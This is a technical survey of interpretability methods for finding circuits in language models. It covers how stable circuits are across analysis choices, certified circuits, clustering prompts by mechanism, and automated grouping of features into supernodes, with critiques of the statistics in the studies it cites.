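| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which decides the sampled prompts | 5 |

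One objective crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, so the results rest on the other 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The main outcome is the *flip rate*, the probability that two combinations chosen at random lead to different statements:

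F = 1 − Σ n(c) · (n(c) − 1) / (N · (N − 1))

where n(c) is the number of combinations that lead to statement c, and N the total.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, found in 41.1% of the combinations, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, found in 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Agreeing on a measure of success in advance would lower the flip rate to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice would leave it above 70%.

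Much of this comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale reports that the median pair of circuits had 4% of their edges in common. But about 18% of all pairs compare a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, and their index can't exceed 0.001 even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges, so the circuits do carry information about where the behaviour is located. Still, analysts who agreed on a size would contradict each other more than a quarter of the time.

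Mahale tested whether these are different descriptions of the same mechanism by checking whether pairs of circuits get the same prompts right. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.015. This is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, which were hardly doing the task, with an accuracy of about 51%. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so the circuits' remaining errors fell on largely different prompts. All these results come from one small model and one task.

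### Keeping edges with a stable sign

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep only the members that survive such changes. The bootstrap filter that Nikankin and colleagues added to EAP-IG looks for edges whose scores keep the same sign:

1. Draw B bootstrap resamples of the training prompts. They used B = 10.
2. Compute every edge's EAP-IG score on each resample.
3. Take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the edge's B scores.
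4. Form the interval μ ± z · σ/√B, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.
5. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side, and use μ as its score.

The interval in step 4 is too narrow. Each of the B scores is already an average over a full-sized resample, so their standard deviation, σ, estimates the standard error of the average score. Dividing σ by √B gives the error in estimating the bootstrap mean from B resamples. Drawing more resamples reduces that error but adds no information about new prompts. With enough resamples, the interval shrinks toward a point, and almost any edge with a nonzero score passes a threshold of zero.

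An edge with μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.08 passes under the published formula, which gives an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 for B = 10 resamples. The usual bootstrap interval, μ ± z · σ, runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, which includes zero, so the sign of the effect is uncertain. If the threshold is zero and the scores are roughly normal, the published rule with ten resamples would keep about half of all edges whose true average effect is zero, instead of the intended 5%. A threshold further from zero makes the rule stricter but doesn't correct the interval. Even a correct 95% interval would admit about 1,600 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges if none of them had an effect, so the filter also needs a correction for the number of edges tested.

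The filter may still be useful as a heuristic. On the validation data, it improved CPR, the score for performance on the task, in all six combinations of model and task. However, CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour, got worse in four of the six, and for Qwen-2.5 on IOI it rose from 0.025 to 0.285. A stable sign also doesn't guarantee stable membership, because an edge's score can be positive on every resample but above the circuit's cut-off on only some of them.

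### Keeping edges that survive every threshold

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, holds the prompt and the scores fixed and varies only the thresholds. The starting point is an attribution graph, in which transcoder features are the nodes and estimated direct effects on a single prompt are the edges. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Prune the graph under B pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. A grid of five by five gives 25 versions.
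2. Give each edge a stability score, the share of versions that contain it.
3. Keep the edges with a score of 1.

Parekh calls edges found in every version "core", those found in at least half of the versions but not all "contingent", and the rest "noise".

If the thresholds are chosen so that each version contains the next stricter one, the edges common to all versions are just the strictest version, and the other runs add nothing. Parekh therefore pairs strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. With nine such pairs, the core matched a single version on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. A full grid of 25 pairs is more doubtful because it includes the pair in which both thresholds are strictest, and that version is the core if tightening a threshold only removes edges.

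In the 25-version analysis, the core kept about 73% of the total edge weight. Edges found in all versions had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges found in only one. This is largely expected because the thresholds remove edges with little influence. The procedure can identify members that depend on a particular cut-off, but it doesn't test whether an edge would appear on another prompt or with another scoring method.

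### In, out or undecided

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go back to varying the data, and give a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery method that returns a list of members:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
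4. Mark a component *in* if its probability of inclusion is above a threshold t, *out* if its probability of exclusion is above t, and *undecided* otherwise.

The final circuit contains only the components marked *in*. Because 1,000 runs only estimate the probabilities, a component's estimated probability has to exceed the threshold t by a statistical margin that accounts for the number of components tested. The results hold with 99.9% confidence.

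The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where adding, removing or replacing one prompt counts as one edit. An edited prompt can affect a run only if it escapes deletion. With r edits, all the edited prompts are deleted together with probability pʳ, and in those runs the edits make no difference. They can therefore change a component's inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A probability above t stays above one half as long as t − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, which gives the largest number of edits covered:

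r = ⌊log(1.5 − t) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, one edit can lower the probability by at most 0.4, so it stays above 0.55. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, so r = 1.

Anani and colleagues state their guarantee as covering labels, so that a component marked *in* or *out* keeps its label under any r edits, but their proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. In the example, one edit could lower a component's probability from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still include the component, but a repeat of the procedure would mark it *undecided* and drop it from the circuit. Edits within the limit therefore can't turn *in* into *out* or the reverse. The circuit as a whole can still change, because these edits can turn either label into *undecided* and the guarantee doesn't cover components that were *undecided* to begin with.

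The guarantee also holds only if the discovery method, settings and way of making corrupted inputs stay the same. It doesn't show that the circuit is faithful, and it doesn't extend to an entirely new set of prompts, because replacing every prompt would take as many edits as there are prompts. The main image experiments used 50 images per class, and the guarantee covered one edit. With 50 images, covering 11 or 59 edits made the circuits noticeably less accurate, but with 1,000 images per class, circuits certified for 59 edits did better than ordinary ones.

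For GPT-2 small, the guarantees covered 8 to 59 edits to datasets of 100 prompts. Guarantees at the higher end of that range required deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. If those empty runs returned empty circuits, no component could reach even the lowest threshold used, 0.85, so the implementation must handle them differently. With so few prompts per run, the vote resembles Li and Subramani's consensus over single-prompt circuits.

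Leaving out undecided components seems to help. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the EAP-IG circuit's accuracy with 58% fewer edges. In an image classifier, certified circuits identified their class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse than certification, so the gain doesn't come from averaging alone. But because the certified circuits beat the full model by 17 points, they are better as class detectors than as descriptions of what the model does.

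The *undecided* label is useful even without the guarantee. Most methods classify every component as in or out, so readers can't tell whether an excluded component fell far short or missed by a single vote. A component may be undecided because its score is near the cut-off or because the model uses it only for some prompts. Parekh's "noise" is a riskier label, since an edge that survives 40% of the threshold settings may still have a real effect.

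### Stable members and causal effects

Parekh compared edges' stability with an approximate measure of the effect of ablating them and found a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two orders agree perfectly. The analysis covered 20 prompts and three threshold settings, so an edge's stability could only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The many resulting ties lower the correlation, but 0.29 is still too weak for researchers to rely on stability instead of ablation tests.

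The core did better as a group. Parekh copied the activations of its nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 34.2 for all nodes in any version. It was only 1.6 for nodes matched to the core on influence, which is strange because they should have shifted the output at least as much as random nodes. But a group can have a large effect even if stability doesn't reliably show which of its members produce it.

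A component can be stable without mattering because reruns repeat a method's systematic errors. For example, attribution patching's estimates had almost no correlation with the true effects of GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs. Rerunning the method on similar prompts could produce much the same inaccurate ranking. Varying the thresholds on a single set of scores can't reveal such an error.

Important components can also be unstable. Suppose two heads do the same job and the discovery method needs only one of them to reach its target. Which head it includes then depends on small differences between samples, so each might appear in half of the circuits and be classed as *undecided*. Ablating either head alone might change little because the other takes over, and only ablating both would show that the model depends on the pair.

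## Separating prompts that the model handles in different ways

Averaging scores over a dataset assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. Researchers combine prompts that look like one task to a person, but the model may use one mechanism for some of them and another for the rest. Rai and colleagues show that averaging can blend two mechanisms into one circuit without reducing faithfulness, and they propose sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the opposite problem, where circuits have different members although the model seems to be doing the same thing.

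### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues built a dataset that clearly violates the assumption by mixing prompts for addition of two numbers with prompts for *entity binding*. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

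| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily take the mixed circuit for a single mechanism that serves both tasks.

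The mixed circuit consists almost entirely of edges from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary or replaceable.

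The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. The mixture doesn't have to be even. When the researchers mixed IOI with sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit matched the dedicated IOI circuit once IOI made up 40% of the prompts. With plain EAP, two of nine pairs were exceptions. In one of them, the mixed circuit in effect covered only arithmetic, scoring 0.71 on that task and 0.08 on entity binding.

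### Variants of one task

A single task may involve several mechanisms, which researchers are more likely to overlook than an accidental mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some IOI variants add a third person, use the passive voice, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Entity-binding variants change the number of boxes, or which position in a list of eight the question is about.

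For each pair of variants that differ in one respect, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other:

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Cᵢ the circuit found on variant i, and Dⱼ the test prompts of variant j. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers drew two bootstrap resamples of a variant's test prompts, measured the difference in the circuit's faithfulness between them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the 95th percentile of these differences, and the median floor was 0.056.

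Across three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Entity binding accounted for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions.

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two may partly overlap. But a poor circuit can also produce a one-way result. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scored only 0.41 on new three-box prompts, while circuits from the six other list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the same prompts. All six pairs involving the three-box circuit count as one-way, probably because the discovery run went badly. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed.

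The researchers' main evidence is the seven pairs that failed in both directions. In the table, "own" is the faithfulness of the circuit found on that variant, and "other" is the faithfulness of the circuit found on its partner.

| Model | Variants A and B | On A: own, other | On B: own, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI: names, letters | 0.73, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1 | IOI: names, letters | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.78 |
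| Qwen2.5 | IOI: names, letters | 0.93, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 | IOI: three people, extra sentence | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 | Boxes: position 1, position 8 | 0.97, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 | Boxes: position 3, position 8 | 1.08, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | Boxes: position 4, position 8 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.63 |

Some of these cases are weaker than others. On position 3 in Qwen, the borrowed circuit scores 0.96, which is closer to the full model than the native circuit's 1.08. It counts as a failure only because the test treats higher scores as better. On position 4, the shortfall of 0.059 barely exceeds the floor of 0.053. The change from names to letters is the most convincing case, because the borrowed circuits fail in both directions in all three models. They still recover more than half of the behaviour, so the mechanisms probably overlap a good deal.

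Wu and colleagues found a much sharper split in GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement. They used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The researchers conclude that different templates activate different circuits. They doubt that a circuit covering a whole task can be found, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. Their comparison shows that the highest-scoring edges depend on the template, but circuits with different edges might still work on each other's prompts.

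### Clustering the prompts

Rai and colleagues call their remedy *data-driven circuit discovery*. It adds one step to the usual workflow, which is to group the prompts before averaging any scores. Their version of that step uses clustering:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. Each prompt now has a list with one score per edge, which makes about a million scores for Llama.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
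3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group separately.

Someone has to choose K. Adding clusters always brings prompts closer to their centres, so a tight fit is no proof that the clusters are real. The researchers used the *gap statistic*, which asks how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in random data:

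Gap(K) = average of log W\*(K) − log W(K)

W(K) is the spread of the prompts around their centres, and W\*(K) is the same quantity for random points scattered over the same range in 20 simulated datasets. The chosen K was the smallest value from 2 to 20 whose gap was no more than one standard error below the gap for K + 1.

When the dataset mixed several tasks, this rule gave 7 clusters for GPT-2 small and Qwen and 11 for Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, the rule split the prompts too finely, giving a median of 10 clusters when there were only two or three variants. The researchers therefore set the number of clusters, K, to the true number of variants. The algorithm still wasn't given each prompt's variant, but no one would know the right K for an unfamiliar dataset.

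To test the clusters, they divided about 1,000 prompts into 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and ran every cluster's circuit on every test prompt. If the clusters correspond to mechanisms, each circuit should be faithful on one group of prompts and poor on the rest. As a control, they split the discovery prompts at random into groups the same sizes as the clusters and found a circuit for each group.

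They also checked that the circuits together cover the data, using the best score on each prompt:

f\*(x) = max over k of f(Cₖ, x)

This number tends to be higher when there are more circuits, because the best of seven scores tends to be high even if the groups are arbitrary. The random splits show how much of the result comes from this effect alone.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the blocks of faithfulness were clear. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuits scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits scored near zero on almost all sequence-completion prompts, while the circuits from random splits worked on both tasks. The results were weaker within tasks. For the seven pairs in the table above, 87% to 100% of prompts fell in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. But only four pairs showed two clear blocks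 of faithfulness, and the random splits showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

So the method works best where the difference is already large. It also has no settled way to assign a new prompt to a cluster, and any errors in EAP-IG's edge scores affect the clusters. The researchers present the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right given these results.

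### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task and the sentence form fixed and varies only how common the words are. In its copying task, a prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, measured in the model's training text. A fifth condition samples words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers matched word length across the bands so that rare words would not also be longer.

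Running ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh words, gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. The difference is small, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words were also bigger in the four larger models. Judging by circuit structure alone, the models seem to process rare and common words somewhat differently.

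The circuits nevertheless worked on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, they were right on 88 to 96% of prompts from their own band and 86 to 95% of prompts from other bands. The researchers use the term *phantom specialisation* for circuits that look adapted to different inputs when tests of what they compute give no reliable sign of it. Their explanation is that a model often has several routes that would work, and small differences in the data can determine which of them ACDC keeps.

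This explanation also accounts for why the edges shared by all five conditions performed poorly on their own. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. Keeping only the edges that appear in every circuit removes routes that most circuits use.

The researchers also tested "band-specific" edges, which they define as edges found in only one condition. They report that when these edges were added to the strict core, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire difference between the core and the full circuit, yet a separate analysis in the paper finds that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test may therefore have added all the edges outside the core,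 including many that several bands share. That would make the high transfer less surprising.

A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 also remained for the edges' own band. The researchers attribute it to the kind of ablation, because it was no longer significant when they ablated with zeros or averages. But with zeros, adding the edges improved the three largest models' accuracy by less than 0.005 on any band, which left little room for a difference between bands. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant. A weak form of specialisation is therefore still possible.

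To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model either copied a word from the prompt or ignored the prompt and gave a memorised answer. Six models passed a separate ablation test, in which, after the first layer, removing the attention heads damaged only copying and removing the MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, against 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a complete change of route, but they may not detect a partial one, such as the change from names to letters in IOI.

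A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Rare and common nouns led to somewhat different circuits, but edges transferred at 94 to 99%, and only one of the five models showed a significant advantage for the circuit's own band (1.9 percentage points). Wu and colleagues also studied agreement, but they varied the sentence template, which this experiment kept fixed, and found two almost disjoint groups of circuits. The models and discovery methods also differed, but sentence form seems likely to affect the choice of edges much more than word frequency does.

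### Telling different mechanisms from different edges

The most useful evidence is how a circuit performs on prompts that researchers didn't use to find it. If two circuits are faithful on their own prompts but fail on each other's, they probably reflect different mechanisms, provided the failure recurs when researchers repeat the circuit search.

Successful transfer is harder to interpret. The circuit found on arithmetic and entity binding works on both tasks because it contains parts of two mechanisms. A large circuit can also transfer better just because it includes more of the model. In the 1.4-billion model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way pairs of Rai and colleagues, who kept every circuit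 at 5% of the edges.

Comparing answers prompt by prompt could reveal differences that an average hides. In the copying task, pairs of circuits in the larger models were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of prompts. Circuits that are each right on 88 to 96% of prompts would agree on about 79 to 92% even if their errors were unrelated, so this agreement doesn't show that the circuits behave identically. Agreement was no lower between bands than within them, which supports the claim that band doesn't matter.

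A more direct test exchanges activations between prompts. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. However, these figures are for the layer where the exchange worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. The answer is largely determined by then, so the result shows that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands, but gives little evidence about how the model reached it. The models settled on their prediction at later layers for rare words, which suggests that the computation may not be quite identical across bands.

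Results also depend on which edges the evaluation keeps. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so it restores many connections that the discovery method removed. For the strict core in the copying task, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85. Two circuits with the same components but different edges become identical under source-level evaluation, so they will seem interchangeable even if they aren't. Both studies ablate individual edges in their main tests, so the choice between edge-level and source-level evaluation can't explain their different conclusions.

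Even edge-level tests show only which connections matter, not what passes along them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on IOI by Franco and colleagues in which the same head kept its general role but carried different signals for different prompt templates. Both studies also include or exclude each edge at all token positions together. If two kinds of prompt use an edge at different positions, a circuit containing that edge will work for both.

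Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of prompts. Changing word frequency does not change the relations between the words, while changing names to letters or moving the queried box may require the model to find the answer differently. There could therefore be phantom specialisation in the first case and real specialisation in the second. The two studies also agree that low overlap alone does not prove that mechanisms differ.

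The two papers disagree about how to treat an edge that scores highly on only some of the prompts. Rai and colleagues treat such edges as a clue to a separate mechanism and cluster the prompts by them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that most runs select, which would remove many of the same edges as noise. One of the clustering results supports this caution. In Llama, the simplest kind of sequence-completion prompt had edge scores distinct enough to make up 199 of the 200 prompts in one cluster, yet the circuits found on each kind of sequence completion also worked on the others.

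Researchers could combine the two approaches by clustering the prompts, finding several circuits per cluster from different samples, and merging any clusters whose circuits work on each other's prompts. This procedure would keep an edge that recurs within one cluster but is missing from the others if the clusters' circuits don't work on each other's prompts.

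## Merging components that play the same role in a circuit

A circuit can be faithful and stable but still too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that, even after pruning, a graph of transcoder features for one short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore merge nodes that play the same role into supernodes. They first did this by hand, and three papers from 2026 automate it. Their methods differ mainly in how they decide that two features have the same role.

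### Grouping by hand

Anthropic's interface shows annotators the texts on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the nodes with the strongest connections to and from it. Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to one word or a few related words. Many features in late layers promote a particular word, and annotators give them labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work to label.

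The annotator then merges features with similar contexts, connections or effects on the output into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also accepted features with several unrelated meanings if one meaning fitted the prompt. In their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They tried clustering features automatically, by the directions they write to and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

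Supernodes are necessary partly because transcoders split concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. "Say 'during'" therefore exists only as a group of features that changes from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

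The best-known example is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, a "Dallas" supernode promotes a "Texas" supernode, which combines with "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They chose the groups before running these tests, so they couldn't have picked members to suit the results. However, the published cases are successes, and the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge.

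Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the tools, and found a similar Texas step in Gemma-2 2B. The web link to an annotated graph stores the members of every supernode, so other researchers can use the graphs as a reference. The link for the Dallas graph lists 19 nodes in five supernodes: six nodes for Texas, five for "capital", four for saying a capital city, two for "state", and two for a preposition followed by a place name. Each node is one feature at one token position. One feature in layer 20 appears at both "Dallas" and "is", but only its "Dallas" node is in the Texas supernode. Annotators chose these groupings, and another annotator might have chosen differently.

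Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that the work takes one to two researcher-hours per graph. According to the post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, people spend the time inspecting each feature on many examples, grouping features by intuition, and revising the groups by trial and error. At two minutes per feature, just reading the examples for 50 features takes 100 minutes.

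Researchers can mislabel a feature even when they read its examples carefully. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to represent any sum ending in 5. They could check their labels for addition features exactly by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that this feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

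### Same causes and same effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process, from finding a circuit to labelling its supernodes. Their main experiments use MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They argue that the usual evidence is too local, because it shows only the token where a neuron is active and the output it promotes from there. In their tests, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

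They therefore give each neuron an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt:

input attribution: aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ, for each token i in the prompt

output contribution: cⱼ = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m, for each candidate next token j

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and yⱼ is the logit of candidate j. The derivatives come from RelP's modified backward pass. The first list estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The second estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the model's top five logits.

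To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 if two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. It ignores the size of the numbers, so a weak neuron can match a strong one. The method sets negative similarities to zero and combines the other two values with a harmonic mean:

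s = 2pq / (p + q)

where p is the input similarity and q the output similarity. If either is zero, so is s.

The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons draw on nearly the same words (p = 0.9) but have little in common in their effects (q = 0.1). Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.09 / 1.0 = 0.18, while an arithmetic mean of 0.5 would make them look moderately similar. If the second neuron instead suppresses the answers that the first one promotes, giving an output similarity of −0.8, ADAG replaces −0.8 with 0, so s is 0.

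The final similarity of two neurons is the average of s over the prompts on which both are in the circuit. If both appear on two of ten prompts, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their similarity is 0.7, because the other eight prompts don't count. This avoids penalising neurons that are rarely needed, but it means a match on a single prompt counts as much as a match on a hundred. Neurons that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts. That could easily happen with the "during" features.

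### Spectral clustering

The similarities form a weighted graph with a link between every pair of similar neurons. *Spectral clustering* looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them:

1. Put the similarities in a matrix A.
2. Add up each row to get every neuron's total similarity, and put these totals on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
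4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
5. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, and group the neurons with k-means.

Small eigenvalues indicate that parts of the graph are only weakly connected to each other. If the graph consisted of k separate pieces, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero, and the coordinates from step 4 would separate the pieces. Weak links between the pieces raise these eigenvalues slightly, but the coordinates still mostly separate the pieces.

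In an example with four neurons, P, Q, R and S, the similarity is 0.9 between P and Q and between R and S, and 0.1 between every other pair. Each neuron has a similarity of 1 with itself, so every row adds up to 2.1. The eigenvalues of L are 0, about 0.19, and about 0.95 twice. Apart from a constant factor, the eigenvectors for the two smallest are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). For k = 2, P and Q get the coordinates (1, 1) and R and S get (1, −1), so k-means easily separates the two pairs.

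Arora and colleagues compared several versions on prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. They used three measures:

- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
- **Size variation.** This is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, so 0 means equal groups.
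- **Opposing pairs.** This is the share of pairs within groups whose output contributions all have opposite signs.

The results below are for 64 groups.

| Method | Silhouette | Size variation | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic mean with negatives set to 0, normalised | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
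| Arithmetic mean with negatives set to 0, unnormalised | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Ward's hierarchical clustering on the joined profiles | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |
| Ordinary spectral clustering on the joined profiles | −0.18 | 7.12 | 22.5% |

Normalisation makes the largest difference. Without it, the harmonic mean gives about the same silhouette score, but group sizes are much less even and many opposing neurons end up together. Two neurons with a similarity of zero can still share a group if both fall into one large group of leftovers. Ordinary spectral clustering is the extreme case, with a size variation of 7.12, which means that a single group holds roughly 80 to 90% of the neurons.

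With the normalised Laplacian, the harmonic mean is only modestly better than the arithmetic mean, and its silhouette score of 0.19 is low. Neurons are on average only about a fifth closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, so many could plausibly belong elsewhere. The silhouette score also uses the same profiles that produced the groups, so it doesn't measure whether those profiles capture what people mean by a role.

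### What the clusters do

Ablating the clusters one at a time provides some outside evidence. For the Dallas prompt, the model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Setting a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without a cluster for the first token of capital cities, the model answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Ablating most of the other clusters individually had little effect.

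The "Dallas Texas" label suggests that clustering by profile may merge steps that should stay separate. Human annotators keep Dallas and Texas apart because the step from one to the other is the main evidence that the model reasons in two steps. A neuron for Dallas and a neuron for Texas can both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles may be similar. The profiles record the two ends of a causal chain but not the order of the steps between them. Using more clusters might separate the two neurons, but the profiles contain no information that marks this division as more important than any other.

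Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes makes the model give dangerous advice about taking pills. They sorted the neurons from about 150 variants of the prompt into 20 clusters. The original prompt produced harmful advice in 28% of sampled replies. Setting a 13-neuron cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, though it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Doubling a cluster triggered mainly by the word "ridiculous" raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%. Setting another cluster to zero stopped all harmful replies, but the researchers think it serves general instruction-following. A large effect on a behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a cluster is specific to it.

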